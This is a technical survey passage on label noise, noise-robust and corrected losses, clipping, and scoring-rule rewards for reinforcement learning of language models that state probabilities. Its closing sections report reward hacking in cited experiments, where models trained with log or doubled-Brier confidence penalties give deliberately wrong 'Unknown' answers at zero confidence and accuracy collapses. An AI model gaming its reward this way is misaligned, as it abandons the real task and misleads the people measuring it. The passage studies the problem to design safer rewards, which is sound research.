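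Models tend to give a low probability to the recorded class of an unusual but correctly labelled example, much as they do for a wrongly labelled one, so noise-tolerant losses reduce the influence of both on training. Ou and Zhang measured this on CIFAR-10 with labels from careless human annotators. Under log loss, wrongly labelled examples had about twice the average influence of correctly labelled ones, while under absolute loss the correctly labelled examples had about 1.3 times the influence of the wrongly labelled ones. This works because networks learn the regular examples first, and the probabilities they give to wrong labels then fall. The network may never learn the hard examples that it hasn't learned by that point. In the curves, training accuracy levels off well below 1 − ε, the share of correct labels.

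If training accuracy rises clearly above 1 − ε, the network is memorizing wrong labels, which can happen even with a noise-tolerant loss. When Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on MNIST with the absolute loss, accuracy on clean test data stayed high. They then repeated the training from the weights of a network that had already memorized its labels under log loss. The new networks overfitted the wrong labels and reached a lower training loss than those started from random weights. The first networks had seemed robust because their training got stuck before reaching the minimum. Ou and Zhang found that networks trained with the absolute loss overfitted even from an ordinary initialization when trained for long enough at a constant learning rate.

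When a classifier fits wrong labels, its test accuracy usually rises early and later falls, while its training accuracy keeps climbing. Hu and Ma show this pattern for generalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. If the label errors are symmetric, finding the peak doesn't require clean labels. Counting mistakes is a loss that meets the symmetry condition, so accuracy on a large held-out set, measured against the recorded labels, peaks at the same time as true accuracy.

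The absolute loss can also make a model miss a rare class entirely. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease and that nobody's risk, given the available tests, is above 0.4. The best forecast under the absolute loss is then 0 for everyone, because no risk exceeds one half. Generalised cross-entropy with γ = 0.7 would turn a risk of 0.4 into a forecast of about 0.2. A model that forecasts 0 for everyone is 99% accurate, so its overall accuracy curve looks excellent. The problem shows up only in a separate curve for each class, because the model never finds any true cases of the disease. The CIFAR experiments can't reveal this problem, because every class in those datasets has the same number of images.

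### Fine-tuning language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and fine-tuning normally applies log loss to each token. Bounding that loss would limit the damage from wrong tokens in the training text. Pretrained models avoid the slow start that bounded losses can cause, because they already give most tokens a reasonable probability, but hard examples still get little weight. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, generalised cross-entropy with γ = 0.7 reduces the token's gradient to less than a hundredth of its size under log loss. That token could be a mistake, but it could also be a fact the fine-tuning is supposed to teach.

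*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) is the closest recent test, but on a narrower task. It trains small models to find names in text, using four datasets labelled by language models. Noise-robust losses worked best when they matched the kinds of mistakes the labelling model made, and no single pattern of mistakes was common to all labellers. The experiments used DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which label existing text, and did not cover models that generate text.

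For models that generate text, *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) instead scores each token in the training answers and leaves the ones that look like noise out of the loss. The remaining tokens keep their full log loss, so the model can still learn quickly from surprising ones, unless the filter has mistaken them for noise.

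## Correcting a score for a known error rate, or clipping it

Noise-tolerant losses help a classifier pick the right class despite label errors, but they distort its probabilities. Anyone with a good estimate of the error rate can avoid this trade-off by building the estimate into a strictly proper rule. Backward correction adjusts the loss, and forward correction adjusts the forecast before scoring it. If the error rate is too uncertain for either correction, clipping extreme forecasts is a cruder option.

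### Backward correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, construct a loss that uses only the recorded label but equals, on average, the loss on the true one. Write *L*(yes) and *L*(no) for the ordinary losses of a given forecast. The corrected losses are

recorded "yes": ((1 − ε₀) *L*(yes) − ε₁ *L*(no)) / (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

recorded "no": ((1 − ε₁) *L*(no) − ε₀ *L*(yes)) / (1 − ε₀ − ε₁).

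When the true answer is "yes", the first line applies with probability 1 − ε₁ and the second with probability ε₁. The *L*(no) terms cancel in the weighted sum, leaving exactly *L*(yes).

With 10% symmetric errors, the corrected loss for a recorded "yes" is 1.125 *L*(yes) − 0.125 *L*(no). In effect, a recorded "yes" counts as 1.125 instead of 1, and a recorded "no" counts as −0.125 instead of 0.

| Forecast *p* | Log, recorded "yes" | Log, recorded "no" | Brier, recorded "yes" | Brier, recorded "no" |
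|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.17 | 2.58 | −0.090 | 0.910 |
| 0.999 | −0.86 | 7.77 | −0.125 | 1.123 |
| 0.999999 | −1.73 | 15.54 | −0.125 | 1.125 |

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, an event is certain, and the forecast is 0.999. The corrected log loss is −0.86 when the label is correct and 7.77 when it is wrong. The expected loss is 0.001, the same as the ordinary log loss on a correct label.

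This averaging works only if the forecast doesn't depend on which labels are wrong. A network that memorizes its training labels gets a negative loss on every example and never incurs the 7.77 that should balance it. Under the log score, the training loss can then fall without limit. In terms of the logit *z*, the corrected log loss for a recorded "yes" is the ordinary log loss minus 0.125*z*, so the size of its gradient in *z* stays above 0.125 however confident the model is. The gradients of the ordinary log loss and the corrected Brier loss both approach zero as the model fits the label, and the corrected Brier loss can't go below −0.125. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, which covers Brier but covers the log score only if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1.

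This affects small models less, because they can't memorize much. For logistic regression, the extra term is linear in *z*, so the training problem stays convex. The guarantee weakens as errors increase, because part of Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the excess loss is proportional to 1/(1 − ε₀ − ε₁), which is 1.25 for 10% symmetric errors and 5 for 40%.

Losses that meet the symmetry condition, such as the absolute loss, need no correction for symmetric errors. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* shows that backward correction only rescales and shifts these losses.

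Weighting the loss is also enough for a user who needs only a yes/no decision. Natarajan and colleagues multiply the loss on recorded "no" labels by α = (1 − ε₁ + ε₀)/2 and the loss on recorded "yes" labels by 1 − α. If a screening programme misses a fifth of cases (ε₁ = 0.2) and raises no false alarms (ε₀ = 0), the weights are 0.4 for "no" and 0.6 for "yes". These weights move the decision threshold back to a true risk of one half. If the error rates are unknown, cross-validation can find α. The weighted model's probabilities still need correcting.

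### Forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, compare backward correction with a method that leaves the loss formula alone. It takes the model's forecast for the true label, works out what that forecast implies about the recorded label, and scores the implied forecast. With symmetric errors, the implied forecast is

*p̃* = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*,

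and the log loss is −ln *p̃* for a recorded "yes" and −ln(1 − *p̃*) for a recorded "no".

The expected log loss is lowest only when *p̃* equals the recorded probability *q̃*. The same formula turns *q* into *q̃* and *p* into *p̃*, and for ε below one half it gives different inputs different outputs, so *p̃* equals *q̃* only when *p* = *q*. The corrected score is therefore strictly proper for the true probability. It is also bounded, because *p̃* can't fall below ε and so the loss can't exceed −ln ε, which is 3.9 for a 2% error rate and 2.3 for 10%.

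The weight function of the corrected score is (1 − 2ε)²/(*p̃*(1 − *p̃*)). At a 2% error rate, it rises from 3.7 for a forecast of one half to only 47 for forecasts of 0 or 1, so it no longer overstates the precision of the records of near-certain events.

During training with forward correction, the size of the gradient on the logit from a recorded "yes" is the difference between the probability that the label is right, given the forecast and the error rate, and the forecast *p* itself. If the forecast is 0.001 and 2% of labels are wrong, a recorded "yes" has only a 4.7% chance of being right, so the gradient is 0.046. It would be 0.999 under the ordinary log score and 0.002 under the Brier score. Forward correction therefore discounts a surprising label about as much as the error rate justifies, and the model can still learn from surprising labels that are correct.

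For the Brier score, the choice between the two corrections hardly matters. With symmetric errors, the forward-corrected Brier loss is the backward-corrected one multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², plus a constant, so both favour the same forecasts in any sample. The choice matters a great deal for the log score, as Patrini and colleagues found when they trained image classifiers with it. With several classes, forward correction combines the forecast with the table of error rates, and backward correction multiplies the list of losses by the table's inverse. These are their test accuracies, in percent:

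| Added label errors | No correction | Backward, true rates | Forward, true rates | Backward, estimated rates | Forward, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.6 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% in five classes | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% in every class | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

In the last row, most labels are wrong, and the wrong labels for a given class all name the same similar class. Forward correction with the true rates still matches the 68.5% accuracy of training without added errors. With rates estimated from a network's own predictions, it does slightly worse than no correction. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. On Clothing1M, where the errors are natural, correction raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% to 69.1% with the backward method and 69.8% with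 the forward method.

Patrini and colleagues note that both corrections are optimal with unlimited data, so they attribute the advantage of forward correction to numerical trouble with the inverse or to harder optimization. Under backward correction, the gradient from a label also doesn't shrink to zero as the model becomes confident, which probably contributes too.

Forward correction does not stop a network from memorizing labels. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, consider a yes/no problem in which every input has a definite answer and 40% of the labels are flipped. A perfect model would have a forward-corrected training loss of 0.673, the entropy of the errors. A model that memorizes every label gets 0.511, which is −ln 0.6, so training still favors memorization. To prevent this, they set a lower limit on the average training loss and reverse the direction of training whenever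 a batch's loss falls below it.

This limit depends only on the average error rate, which is convenient but can make it too high or too low. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, the limit is 0.098. If the same number of errors all fall in a tenth of the cases, a perfect model's loss is only 0.050, and the limit would keep the model from reaching it. If the outcomes themselves are uncertain, as with weather, a perfect model's loss is higher than the limit, which then gives less protection.

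Toner and Storkey also show that generalised cross-entropy is a forward correction, meaning a proper loss applied after a model of the label errors, though here the model is implicit. At the popular setting of γ = 0.7, that model leaves a probability of 1 unchanged but turns a true probability of 0.9 into a recorded probability of 0.66. This may suit annotators who make mistakes only on ambiguous pictures, but it does not suit a typist or a program that also gets some obvious cases wrong.

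### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Suppose 2% of labels are wrong, but we correct for 1% or 4%. With assumed rate *e*, the best forecast under either correction is (*q̃* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this value falls outside [0, 1].

| True probability | No correction | Assuming 1% | Assuming 2% | Assuming 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 0.03 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
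| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0 |

Assuming half the real error rate removes about half the distortion. Assuming twice the real rate produces a forecast of 0 for every event with a true probability below 2.1%, and a forecast of 1 for every event above 97.9%. For an event with a true probability of 0.01, assuming half the rate gives a forecast of 0.02, and assuming twice the rate gives 0. Against true labels, both forecasts have an excess Brier loss of 0.0001, but the excess log loss is 0.003 for the forecast of 0.02 and infinite for the forecast of 0. Assuming twice the rate also makes backward correction of the log score unstable for this event, because the training loss falls without limit as the forecast approaches 0.

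It is therefore safer to assume an error rate that is too low than one that is too high. The hand check of automatically settled forecasting questions put their error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%, so a team that must avoid false certainties should correct for a rate closer to 1.6% than to 9.8%. A lower rate is also safer if near-certain questions are easier to settle than the rest, because the average rate is then too high for near-certain forecasts, which the correction changes most.

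### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, a common training trick, replaces each label with a blend of the label and a uniform distribution. For a yes/no question with smoothing rate *r*, "yes" becomes 1 − *r*/2 and "no" becomes *r*/2. Forward correction applies the same kind of blend to the forecast instead of the label. When *r* = 2ε, both methods map 0 to ε and 1 to 1 − ε.

Forward correction cancels the distortion that label errors cause in the best forecast, while label smoothing adds to it. For a certain event with 2% of labels flipped, the best forecast is 1 under forward correction, 0.98 with no correction and 0.961 with smoothing at *r* = 0.04. Smoothing also leaves the log loss unbounded. It can still help a network trained on limited data, because the network no longer has to forecast 0 or 1 to fit a single label perfectly.

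Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, allow the smoothing rate to be negative. A rate of −2ε/(1 − 2ε) reproduces backward correction exactly. With 10% errors it is −0.25, which turns the labels into the 1.125 and −0.125 of the earlier example. If *r*\* is the rate that works best on clean labels, the best rate with symmetric errors is

(*r*\* − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If a network does best with a smoothing rate of *r*\* = 0.1 on clean labels, its best rate is 0.0625 when 2% of labels are wrong, zero at 5% and −0.125 at 10%. This is because flipped labels already have a smoothing effect, which is too strong above 5%. In tests on small datasets, Wei and colleagues also found that the best rate went from positive to negative as errors became more common. They recommend training with ordinary log loss first and switching to a negative rate once the network has learned the easy and mostly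 correct examples.

### Scoring forecasters without the true answers

Backward correction is better suited to evaluation than to training, because a forecaster who reports before seeing the recorded label can't fit the label's errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use the formula from Natarajan and colleagues to score forecasts against a faulty substitute for the truth. The expected corrected score equals the score against the true outcome, so honest reporting is still the unique best strategy.

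Corrected scores vary more at random than scores from correct labels, because the correction divides the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" by 1 − ε₀ − ε₁, and label errors make rare outcomes appear more often. If events have a true probability of 0.001 and the error rate is 2%, a forecaster who says 0.001 needs about 900 questions under corrected Brier, or 2,800 under corrected log, for their expected lead over one who says 0.021 to reach two standard errors. With correct labels, either rule would need about 1/22 as many questions.

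If nobody has even a faulty answer key, another participant's report can be used instead. Liu and Chen estimate the error rates of such reports from three frequencies: how often one person says "yes", how often two people both say it about the same question, and how often three people all do. Suppose 30% of the true answers are "yes", and people wrongly say "no" to a fifth of those and "yes" to a tenth of the others. The three frequencies are then 31%, 19.9% and 15.4%, and solving the equations recovers the original rates. The only outside fact needed is whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer, because otherwise a crowd that reversed every answer would look the same as an honest one.

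The method assumes that people make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every question. In one set of questions about state capitals, it estimated error rates of 51% and 19%, close to the true rates of 53% and 23%. For judgments of skin lesions, it estimated 13% and 29% when the true rates were 29% and 43%. Mistakes that people share would produce this kind of underestimate. Even so, on data from a geopolitical forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants, Liu and Chen found that the surrogate scores came close to the participants' true Brier scores.

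*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that applied the method to forecasts about the reliability of scientific claims. Many of the questions would never resolve, so the project used surrogate scores to decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily. For the same reason, it could not confirm that it had picked out the best forecasters.

### Clipping and flooring

Clipping needs only a rough idea of the error rate. It confines every yes/no forecast to the range from *t* to 1 − *t* before scoring it. At *t* = 0.01 the largest log loss is 4.6.

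When labels are correct, reporting the true probability still gives the best expected score under clipping, but other reports can do equally well. If the true probability is 0.003 and the limit is 0.01, every report from 0 to 0.01 is scored as 0.01, which gives the best expected score available. The clipped score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster gains nothing by misreporting a probability below the limit or by working out its exact value.

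Unlike clipping, flooring raises only the probability of the recorded outcome, and only when that probability is below the floor. A forecaster who gives the recorded outcome a probability of 1 therefore has a loss of zero, whereas under clipping the loss would be −ln(1 − *t*). *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, proves that flooring makes the log score improper. The log version of its reward uses a floor of 0.001, which limits the loss to 6.91.

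Suppose an event has a probability of 0.0005 and clipping caps the log loss at 6.91. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.0005 × 6.91 if the event happens, plus 0.9995 × 0.0005 if it doesn't, for a total of 0.00395. A forecaster who says 0 has the same loss if the event happens and none if it doesn't, so their expected loss is 0.00345. Falsely claiming certainty therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.0005 per question. The Brier score, which Ye and colleagues used in their main experiments, needs no floor.

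Reporting 0 has a lower expected loss than reporting honestly whenever an outcome's probability is below about 2.7 times the floor, so the incentive to report 0 extends to probabilities above the floor. With a floor of 0.001 and a probability of 0.002, for instance, the expected loss is 0.0138 for a report of 0 and 0.0144 for an honest report. Symmetric label errors can remove this incentive, because they keep every recorded probability at or above the error rate ε. With 2% errors and the same floor, a forecaster no longer gains by claiming certainty. But raising the floor to match the error rate restores the incentive over a wider range of probabilities. With both at 0.02, the best report is 0 for every event with a true probability below about 3.4%.

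Clipping has a version of this fault when there are three or more classes. Raising each small probability to the limit makes the total exceed 1. Rescaling the forecast to total 1 then gives a slightly better expected score for reporting zero for an unlikely class than for reporting its true probability. If the true probabilities are 0.9, 0.095 and 0.005 and the limit is 0.01, moving the last 0.005 to the other two classes raises the expected score by about 0.00002. This gain is too small to matter in most evaluations, but it could push a model towards reporting false zeros over a long training run.

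### Choosing a clip level

The best limit is still the average recorded probability of the questions it affects. This average is close to ε when nearly all of those questions are about almost impossible events, and close to 2ε when true probabilities are spread evenly, as in the earlier example. An estimated error rate is therefore a sensible starting point, and a limit of up to twice that rate is reasonable for a test with few near-certainties.

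A wrong estimate of the error rate does less harm with clipping than with forward correction. When 2% of labels are wrong and the true probability is 0.001, an honest forecaster's excess log loss is 0.044 without clipping, 0.005 with a clipping limit of 0.01, 0.00002 with a limit of 0.02, and 0.006 with a limit of 0.04. If we estimate the error rate at 4.9% and clip at 0.05, the excess is 0.015 when the true rate is 1.6% and 0.020 when it is 9.8%, compared with 0.032 and 0.361 without clipping.

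Setting the clipping limit too high loses information that correct labels provide. One baseline that Ye and colleagues tested clips yes/no forecasts to between 0.05 and 0.95, a convention that would suit labels with about 5% errors. If the labels are correct, clipping a forecast to 0.05 when the true probability is 0.001 adds an average of 0.046 to the log loss per question. A limit of 0.04 also gives forecasts of 0.001 and 0.03 the same score, although labels with 2% errors provide little information about that difference.

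Clipping is less suitable as a training loss. The clipped loss has zero gradient for forecasts beyond the limit, so a model that wrongly gives an event a probability of 0.001 learns nothing from that example when the event happens. Forward correction with a cautiously low error rate still gives a nonzero gradient there, as does the plain Brier score, though its gradient is smaller.

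## Choosing a reward for a language model that states probabilities

A classifier computes its probability as a number, so training can adjust it directly using the gradient of the loss. A language model usually writes some reasoning and then a forecast such as 0.07. Because that forecast is text, the gradient of the score can't pass through it to the model's parameters. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt a question several times, grade each attempt with a scoring rule, and train the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

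### How a score becomes an update

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, often eight, each with its own reasoning and forecast. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

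Suppose the model samples four forecasts for an event that does not happen. These are the advantages if the record is correct ("no") and if it is wrong ("yes"):

| Forecast | Log, "no" | Log, "yes" | Brier, "no" | Brier, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.037 | −1.15 | +0.0032 | −0.067 |
| 0.02 | +0.027 | −0.46 | +0.0029 | −0.047 |
| 0.05 | −0.005 | +0.46 | +0.0008 | +0.011 |
| 0.10 | −0.059 | +1.15 | −0.0068 | +0.103 |

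Under both rules, the false "yes" reinforces the worst forecast much more strongly than a correct "no" discourages it. The rules differ in how large this update is relative to updates from other questions. If the forecasts for an even-odds event are 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, the largest advantage is 0.33 under the log score and 0.16 under Brier. The false "yes" therefore has about three and a half times as much influence as an ordinary outcome under the log score, and about two-thirds as much under Brier.

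Suppose many questions are like the one in the table, with a true probability of 0.001, and 2% of labels are wrong. Under the log score, each such question adds about a third as much random variation to training as an even-odds question does, measured by the average squared advantage. With correct labels, it would add 4% as much. Under Brier, it adds less than 1% as much, even with the label errors.

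When a classifier trains on log loss, the gradient from one label with respect to the logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Reinforcement learning removes that limit because the reward itself sets the size of the update. A forecast of 0.000001 for an event recorded as "yes" enters its group of sampled answers with a log loss of 13.8, and the loss grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

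The extra variation does not change what the model learns on average. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average reward multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/*G*, where *G* is the number of answers in the group, without changing its direction. A strictly proper reward therefore still favours the recorded probability, but training with the log score may need more samples or smaller steps to reach it.

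### Five scoring rules on one model

The most complete comparison so far is *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b five times, changing only the reward. The training set had 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, and the test set had 965 more, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". For each question the model saw only articles published before the forecast date.

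The five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family. One beta score (α = 2, β = 8) puts the most weight on probabilities near 0.125, and the other (α = β = 8) concentrates its weight around 0.5. Turtel and colleagues clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped a forecast's log loss at about 6.9. They gave unreadable answers a log loss of 8. Without the clipping, a model could have scored better with an unreadable answer than with a very bad forecast.

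They then sampled five forecasts for each test question and averaged the results. In this table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bins. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not.

| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
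|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

For scale, a forecast of 28.5% on every question would have had a log loss of 0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204.

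Training with the log and Brier rewards gave nearly the same accuracy. The Brier-trained model led by 0.0005 on the Brier score, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in its improvement over the untrained model (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031). The ranking also depended on how the forecasts were sampled. The beta (2, 8) model had the best Brier score and log loss with one forecast per question, but the Brier-trained model led on both with the median of five.

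Repeating the log and Brier runs with three random seeds gave the log reward a slight advantage. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training, and the average calibration errors were 0.043 and 0.066. All three log-trained models had a lower log loss than all three Brier-trained ones, which would happen one time in 20 if the two rewards were equivalent. The two groups' Brier scores overlapped, and the run with the best Brier score used the Brier reward.

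The clearest failure was the beta (8, 8) reward, whose calibration error was close to that of the untrained model. Its weight at a probability of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 earned almost the same reward. Most of the questions resolved "no", so many good forecasts were in that range.

Turtel and colleagues also split each model's improvement into three parts: less systematic bias, less random noise in the forecasts, and more information about the outcome. Across the three seeds, Brier training added more information than log training, which reduced bias and noise more. Averaging several forecasts reduces noise, so it should help the Brier-trained model more. In the main run, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0026 for the log-trained model. This is a small reason to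 prefer Brier if a team can draw several samples per question, and log if it acts on single forecasts.

These results come from one model and one set of training settings. Turtel and colleagues did not tune the settings for each rule, and rewards with different ranges can need different step sizes. They also left out questions they could not resolve unambiguously, so their labels probably had fewer errors than most.

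An earlier report, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, describes training the same model on about 10,000 questions. The forecasting company Mantic wrote it as a guest post for Thinking Machines in March 2026. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, and suggested that a bounded reward gives less variable updates. With the Brier reward, the model's log loss on a separate forecasting tournament fell from about 0.43 to 0.38, level with the best general-purpose models of the time. Training a model on one proper rule can therefore greatly improve its score on another.

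Mantic published no figures for its log runs, so we can't tell how unstable they were. The two reports are compatible if the instability came from extreme forecasts, because clipping at 0.001 greatly reduces the penalty for them. Clipping is also less harmful in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, because the model can still learn from differences in reward between its samples unless all of them are beyond the limit.

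### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it removes the incentive to state honest probabilities that a proper scoring rule provides.

To see why, suppose that the forecasts in a group are all close to *p* and have a standard deviation of *s*. If the record is "yes", a small increase in the forecast raises the reward at the rate (1 − *p*)*w*(*p*), where *w* is the rule's weight function. A forecast that is higher than the group's average by *d* has an advantage of about *d*(1 − *p*)*w*(*p*), and the standard deviation of the rewards is about *s*(1 − *p*)*w*(*p*). Dividing one by the other leaves *d*/*s*. If the record is "no", the same steps give −*d*/*s*. With a recorded probability of *q̃*, the expected advantage is

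*q̃* × *d*/*s* − (1 − *q̃*) × *d*/*s* = (2*q̃* − 1) *d*/*s*.

Both *p* and *w* have disappeared. For any *q̃* above one half, a higher forecast does better, however high the group's forecasts already are. One "yes" now balances one "no", as under the absolute loss, so training pushes the forecast towards 0 or 1. This happens with every smooth proper rule, whether or not it is bounded.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the forecasts are 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. Under the plain Brier reward, the expected advantage of the 0.72 forecast is −0.0001, so the model has almost no incentive to change its forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation changes that advantage to +0.48.

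Ye and colleagues derive a more general result, for any number of outcomes and any spread of forecasts. In large groups, the division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With several outcomes, this can make forecasts too confident, too cautious, or wrong in some other way. They tested this by training the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under both the Brier and log scores. In every run with the division, accuracy stayed about the same during training, but the forecasts became too extreme and both scores got steadily worse.

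Because accuracy hardly changes, a team that tracks only accuracy will miss the problem. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both left out the division. Anyone who trains a model to state probabilities should check this setting before choosing between log and Brier, since it can spoil training with either rule.

### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

For many questions, a model must both find an answer and state how likely it is to be correct. For example, it might solve a maths problem and give an 80% probability that its answer is correct. Developers usually train such models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty.

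Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a scoring rule for the stated confidence. Their reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier loss. Let *q* be the chance that the model's answer is correct and *p* the confidence it states. The expected reward is

*q* − [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The expected reward is highest when the confidence *p* equals *q*, and it is then *q*². Because *q*² rises with *q*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

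With the log loss in place of Brier, honest confidence gives an expected reward of

*q* + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

The average reward for an honest attempt is 1 when *q* is 1, 0 when *q* is 0, and negative for every *q* between 0 and about 0.65. If the model's best answer has a 27% chance of being correct, an honest attempt earns −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0, so the model can get a higher reward by being perfectly calibrated but useless.

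The same approach shows which rewards are safe. Suppose the model finds a slightly better answer, which raises *q*. Its stated confidence already maximized the expected reward, so adjusting it has no first-order effect. The expected reward therefore changes in proportion to the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong at that confidence. For the reward to be safe, this difference must not be negative at any level of confidence.

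At a confidence of zero, the scoring rule gives a correct answer its largest penalty and a wrong answer none. The reward for correctness must be at least as large as that penalty, or the model could get a higher total reward by answering wrongly. The minimum reward is 1 for the Brier and spherical scores, 1.57 for the halfway rule of the beta family, and 6.9 for a log score clipped at 0.001. Clipping alone therefore does not make the log score safe when a correct answer is worth only 1.

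Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the relevant paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
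|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness − Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness − log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The log term did slightly worse, but it did not lead the model to give wrong answers on purpose. It did have that effect in an artificial task, where the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The prompt allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log term, the model gave that answer almost every time and had zero accuracy, compared with 34% with the Brier term.

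Removing the correctness reward is worse. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier loss alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero. They prevented this by starting from a model already trained for correctness and applying the Brier reward only to the text that discusses and states the confidence. Accuracy was then 62.0% and the calibration error 0.08. This method is useful for a team that wants a different scoring rule, because the confidence reward no longer influences the choice of answer.

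They also trained separate classifiers to predict whether the model's answers were correct, and neither log loss nor squared loss was reliably better for this. For the model trained on HotpotQA, log loss gave a lower calibration error on the six other datasets (0.24 against 0.33). For a model trained on maths problems, squared loss gave the lower error (0.27 against 0.33).

### A bounded penalty can still reward wrong answers

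An honest attempt can have a negative expected reward even when the penalty is bounded. Doubling the Brier term, for example, makes the expected reward *q* − 2*q*(1 − *q*), or *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative when *q* is between 0 and one half. The maximum penalty is then 2, while a correct answer is worth only 1.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with several rewards on two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA, one of which had two sources removed at random from each question. These are the accuracies in percent:

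| Questions | Correctness only | − Brier | − 2 × Brier | − log | − log/5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| HotpotQA, all sources | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 |

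On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero under both the log term and the doubled Brier term. On HotpotQA with sources removed, accuracy fell but not to zero, and it fell most on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. Dividing the log term by 5.3 prevented the collapse. With that scaling, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than the best answer only if the best answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

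The theory does not predict when a model will discover the trick. The hard BigMath questions had a success rate of about 32%, well below both thresholds, but the model kept trying to answer them. Perhaps this was because BigMath also has many easy problems, where an honest attempt earns a high reward. Damani and colleagues' log-trained model may have avoided the collapse for a similar reason. A team can't rely on this, because changing the dataset could trigger the collapse.

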